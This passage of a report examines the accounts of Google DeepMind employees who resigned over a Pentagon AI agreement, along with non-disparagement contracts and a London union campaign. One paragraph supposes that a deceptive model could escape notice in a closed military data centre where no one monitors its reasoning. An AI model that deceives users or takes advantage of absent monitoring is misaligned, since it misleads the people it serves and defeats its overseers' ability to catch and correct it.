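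The same caution applies to Kirsch's claim that Google knows little about how the Pentagon uses its AI. Turner says managers often reassured staff that the Pentagon had "only API access", which he thinks misleadingly implied that its requests would pass through Google's own servers. He suggests that Google instead delivers servers to a closed military data centre, where the Pentagon's software sends requests to Gemini without any connection back to Google. This fits the products Google sells for classified networks, but Turner calls it a guess, and he had no inside knowledge of the installation.

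Turner raises a further problem, which bears on Kirsch's worry about superintelligence. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs that a model is deceiving its users. Google DeepMind discusses such monitoring in its safety framework. Google's specialists could not do it in a closed military data centre, and Turner doubts that the military has trained people who would. A deceptive model might therefore escape notice where it could do great harm. Turner does not claim that Gemini deceives its users now.

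Liguori supports Kirsch on a smaller point, that it is difficult to raise objections inside the company. She told Breese that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels, and the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language". This is her account alone. Turner had a better experience in February. He called on colleagues in a Google DeepMind discussion channel to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 responded with a heart. But he understood that Google disapproved of staff organising through its large channels, so he contacted those people privately about the petition.

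### Where they differ from him

The four disagree about how much military work Google should do. Turner would have accepted a good deal of it. He signed the April letter against all classified work only because he thought the wrong limit was better than none. Kirsch has not said how much he would accept. The better governance Kirsch wanted might have satisfied Turner, but probably not Mayrhofer or Liguori.

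Liguori's objections also go well beyond the Pentagon. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, she wrote that she no longer believed Google's technology would benefit society overall. She could imagine a world in which AI helped to cut waste and protect ecosystems, but thought that racing to deploy AI agents now would be "a net evil". Kirsch, by contrast, said only that Google's governance was too weak for it to develop superintelligence safely.

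Her case against Project Nimbus closely parallels his in one respect. According to Breese, the contract forbids Google and Amazon to shut down their services in Israel or to deny them to particular parts of the government. If so, in 2021, five years before the April agreement, Google had already given up much of its power to refuse a government customer. Breese noted that Google told Time magazine it does not aim this work at secret or very sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. Training documents leaked to The Intercept in 2022 indicated that the defence ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking.

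Those details came from leaked documents and journalists' investigations, not from people who had resigned. Details of the Pentagon's use of Gemini may emerge the same way. Neither Turner nor Liguori describes a military operation that used Gemini, and Mayrhofer is not reported to have described one. An engineer who improves the power grid would have no reason to see such an operation, and the few Google employees who might have the necessary clearances could go to prison for talking about one.

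### Who is missing from the record

People who resign in protest tend to object more strongly than their colleagues and to be able to manage without the salary, and they have a reason to present the decision as simple. Turner is fairly open that his was not. He began to think about leaving in February, and he believes he would have stayed only a few more months if Google had not signed.

Employees who support the agreement barely appear in the coverage. Kent Walker defended Google's military work in his memo to staff, and Hassabis has argued for working with democratic governments, but no employee below the company's leadership seems to have publicly defended the deal under their own name. Such employees very likely exist, since Google employs many former soldiers and officials, and some staff must think that the US military should have good AI or that the choice belongs to elected politicians.

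Employees who support the deals have little reason to say so publicly. The company has already done what they wanted, and speaking up may annoy their colleagues. Reporters covering a protest also look for protesters to interview.

The number of signatures gives only a rough idea of opinion. Alphabet has around 190,000 employees, so even a thousand signatures on the April letter would be about 0.5% of staff. Many of the others never saw the letter, and some who agreed with it may have been afraid to sign. Opinion may also vary by country. One DeepMind employee interviewed for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) thought that people in the United States worried more about AI's threat to human survival than about military contracts. Nobody has published a survey of Google's staff on the agreement, so it is impossible to know whether most of Kirsch's colleagues agreed with him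 or only a small minority did.

### The lifelong ban on criticism

Critics had a further reason to stay quiet. When Liguori resigned, she made public the lifelong non-disparagement clause in Google DeepMind's contract for researchers.

A confidentiality clause protects secrets, such as the design of an unreleased model, but a non-disparagement clause can also cover opinions formed entirely from public information. Kirsch's remark that Google's governance was not "meaningful or sufficient" revealed no secret, but it would probably count as disparagement.

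Employers in Britain cannot use a contract to stop a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects, but the law often would not protect a general opinion that a company has weak oversight. It is also unclear whether a court would enforce a lifelong ban on criticism, according to a Washington Post report summarised in InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026) ("Google employees forbidden to talk about AI").

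The clause can discourage people from speaking even if Google never takes anyone to court. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but the risk of a lawsuit from one of the world's most valuable companies was different. Her disclosure led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts. InternetUA wrote that dozens of them discussed the clause in a special group, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, also reported growing frustration in the London office.

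Liguori looked into other leading AI companies and found none with a clause as restrictive. OpenAI had something similar until 2024, when it was still asking departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement terms. It dropped the terms after press reports and then released many former employees from them.

Reports of what Google has changed seem to conflict, but most of the differences disappear once the changes are put in order:

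- **Former staff.** In the first week of November, an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Breese's article calls this a U-turn. As Radar Digital reported it, Google said that it does not apply the clause to former employees, which makes it sound more like an existing practice.
- **New staff.** Google removed the restrictions that apply after employment from the contracts of new hires, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).
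- **Existing staff.** Their contracts had not changed by 5 November. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote that Google was looking to amend them retroactively. No report says that it has done so.

"U-turn" is therefore a fair description of the promise to former staff, but too strong for the contracts as a whole. People who joined before the change still have the clause in their contracts and must rely on an executive's word that Google will not use it after they leave, which is the kind of trust Kirsch complained about. A former employee who relied on that promise might be able to enforce it in court, but an amended contract would be much safer.

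Kirsch's own terms are not public. His contract probably included the clause, because InternetUA wrote that most staff at the London laboratory signed it when they were hired, and he rejoined in September 2024, well before Google changed its contracts for new hires. He could have negotiated different terms, though, and he has not mentioned the clause in any reported remark.

Google does not seem to have punished him for publicly attacking the April agreement while he still worked there. This one case is weak evidence of how the company would treat a less prominent employee, or one who disclosed something new.

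The clause also gave critics among other staff a reason to say nothing in public, so some opposition has probably gone unreported. It does not explain why so few supporters of the agreement have spoken, since they could praise Google freely. Even without the clause, staff could not disclose the most important evidence, because they would still have to keep confidential information and military secrets.

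### The union campaign

Kirsch argued in June that staff needed collective representation. A campaign for it was already well under way at Google DeepMind's London office. In early May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) had announced a 98% vote in favour of seeking recognition.

The 98% refers to the union members at Google DeepMind who voted, not to all the laboratory's staff. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) specifies that the voters were employees who belonged to its technology branch, UTAW, but does not give their number, so the result could represent anything from a few dozen people to several hundred. People who have already joined a union are also likely to want it recognised. The Google DeepMind spokesperson who told Nolan that there had been "no vote to unionize" had a fair point, and headlines that suggested otherwise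 were misleading.

The CWU applied jointly with Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, and the unions gave Google ten working days to reply. The employees wanted an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work, as Kirsch did. They also asked Google to restore its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and to stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries. The campaign's plans included protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini.

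A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a union might win staff a place in the company's ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board. Hassabis had defended his own place in decision-making in similar terms, but staff would choose their representative, and Google could not simply replace that person.

The campaign began before the April agreement. The two unions had already applied for recognition at Google UK, and the Central Arbitration Committee's official record of the case, *CAC Outcome* (2025), is dated 21 November 2025. In May, Google told Nolan that it still had no recognised union in Britain. Steinhorn wrote that much of the early support came from concern about Israel's use of Google's technology in Gaza, which suggests that the Pentagon was not the original cause.

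On 19 May, Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on such disputes, to impose recognition.

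The two sides also disagree about what a recognised union could discuss. According to Steinhorn, Google's lawyers argue that staff may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. Google had already described the request in narrow terms in May, when a spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) said it had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday".

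Google is largely right about what the law can force it to negotiate. In Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, the unions asked employees to back bargaining over the same three subjects, "Pay, Hours & Holidays". A worker who signed it hoping to stop a Pentagon contract was supporting something much narrower, at least on paper. The organisers still want a right to refuse certain work in their first collective agreement, but they would have to persuade or pressure Google to agree to it.

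The employees may have some leverage. Google DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and employees who spoke to Steinhorn said the company worries about losing them. Liguori, who took part in the campaign before she resigned, said a strike would be very costly because models such as Gemini need constant maintenance, though she did not think one was near. Steinhorn is sympathetic to the campaign, and The Worker Agency, which publishes her newsletter, does communications work for labour groups. Her description of Google's managers as "timid" towards the union comes from the union's supporters.

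By 1 December the staff had still not voted. In May the CWU had expected a formal ballot "in the coming months", and Steinhorn now said it was coming soon but gave no date. The ballot would cover about 1,200 employees in London, and the union would win if more people voted for it than against. The organisers hope that over half the office will vote. If exactly half did, 301 votes would be enough to win. Kirsch and Liguori, two of the campaign's best-known supporters, can no longer vote because they have left. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that another union, Prospect, had gained access to Google's British offices under a new law.
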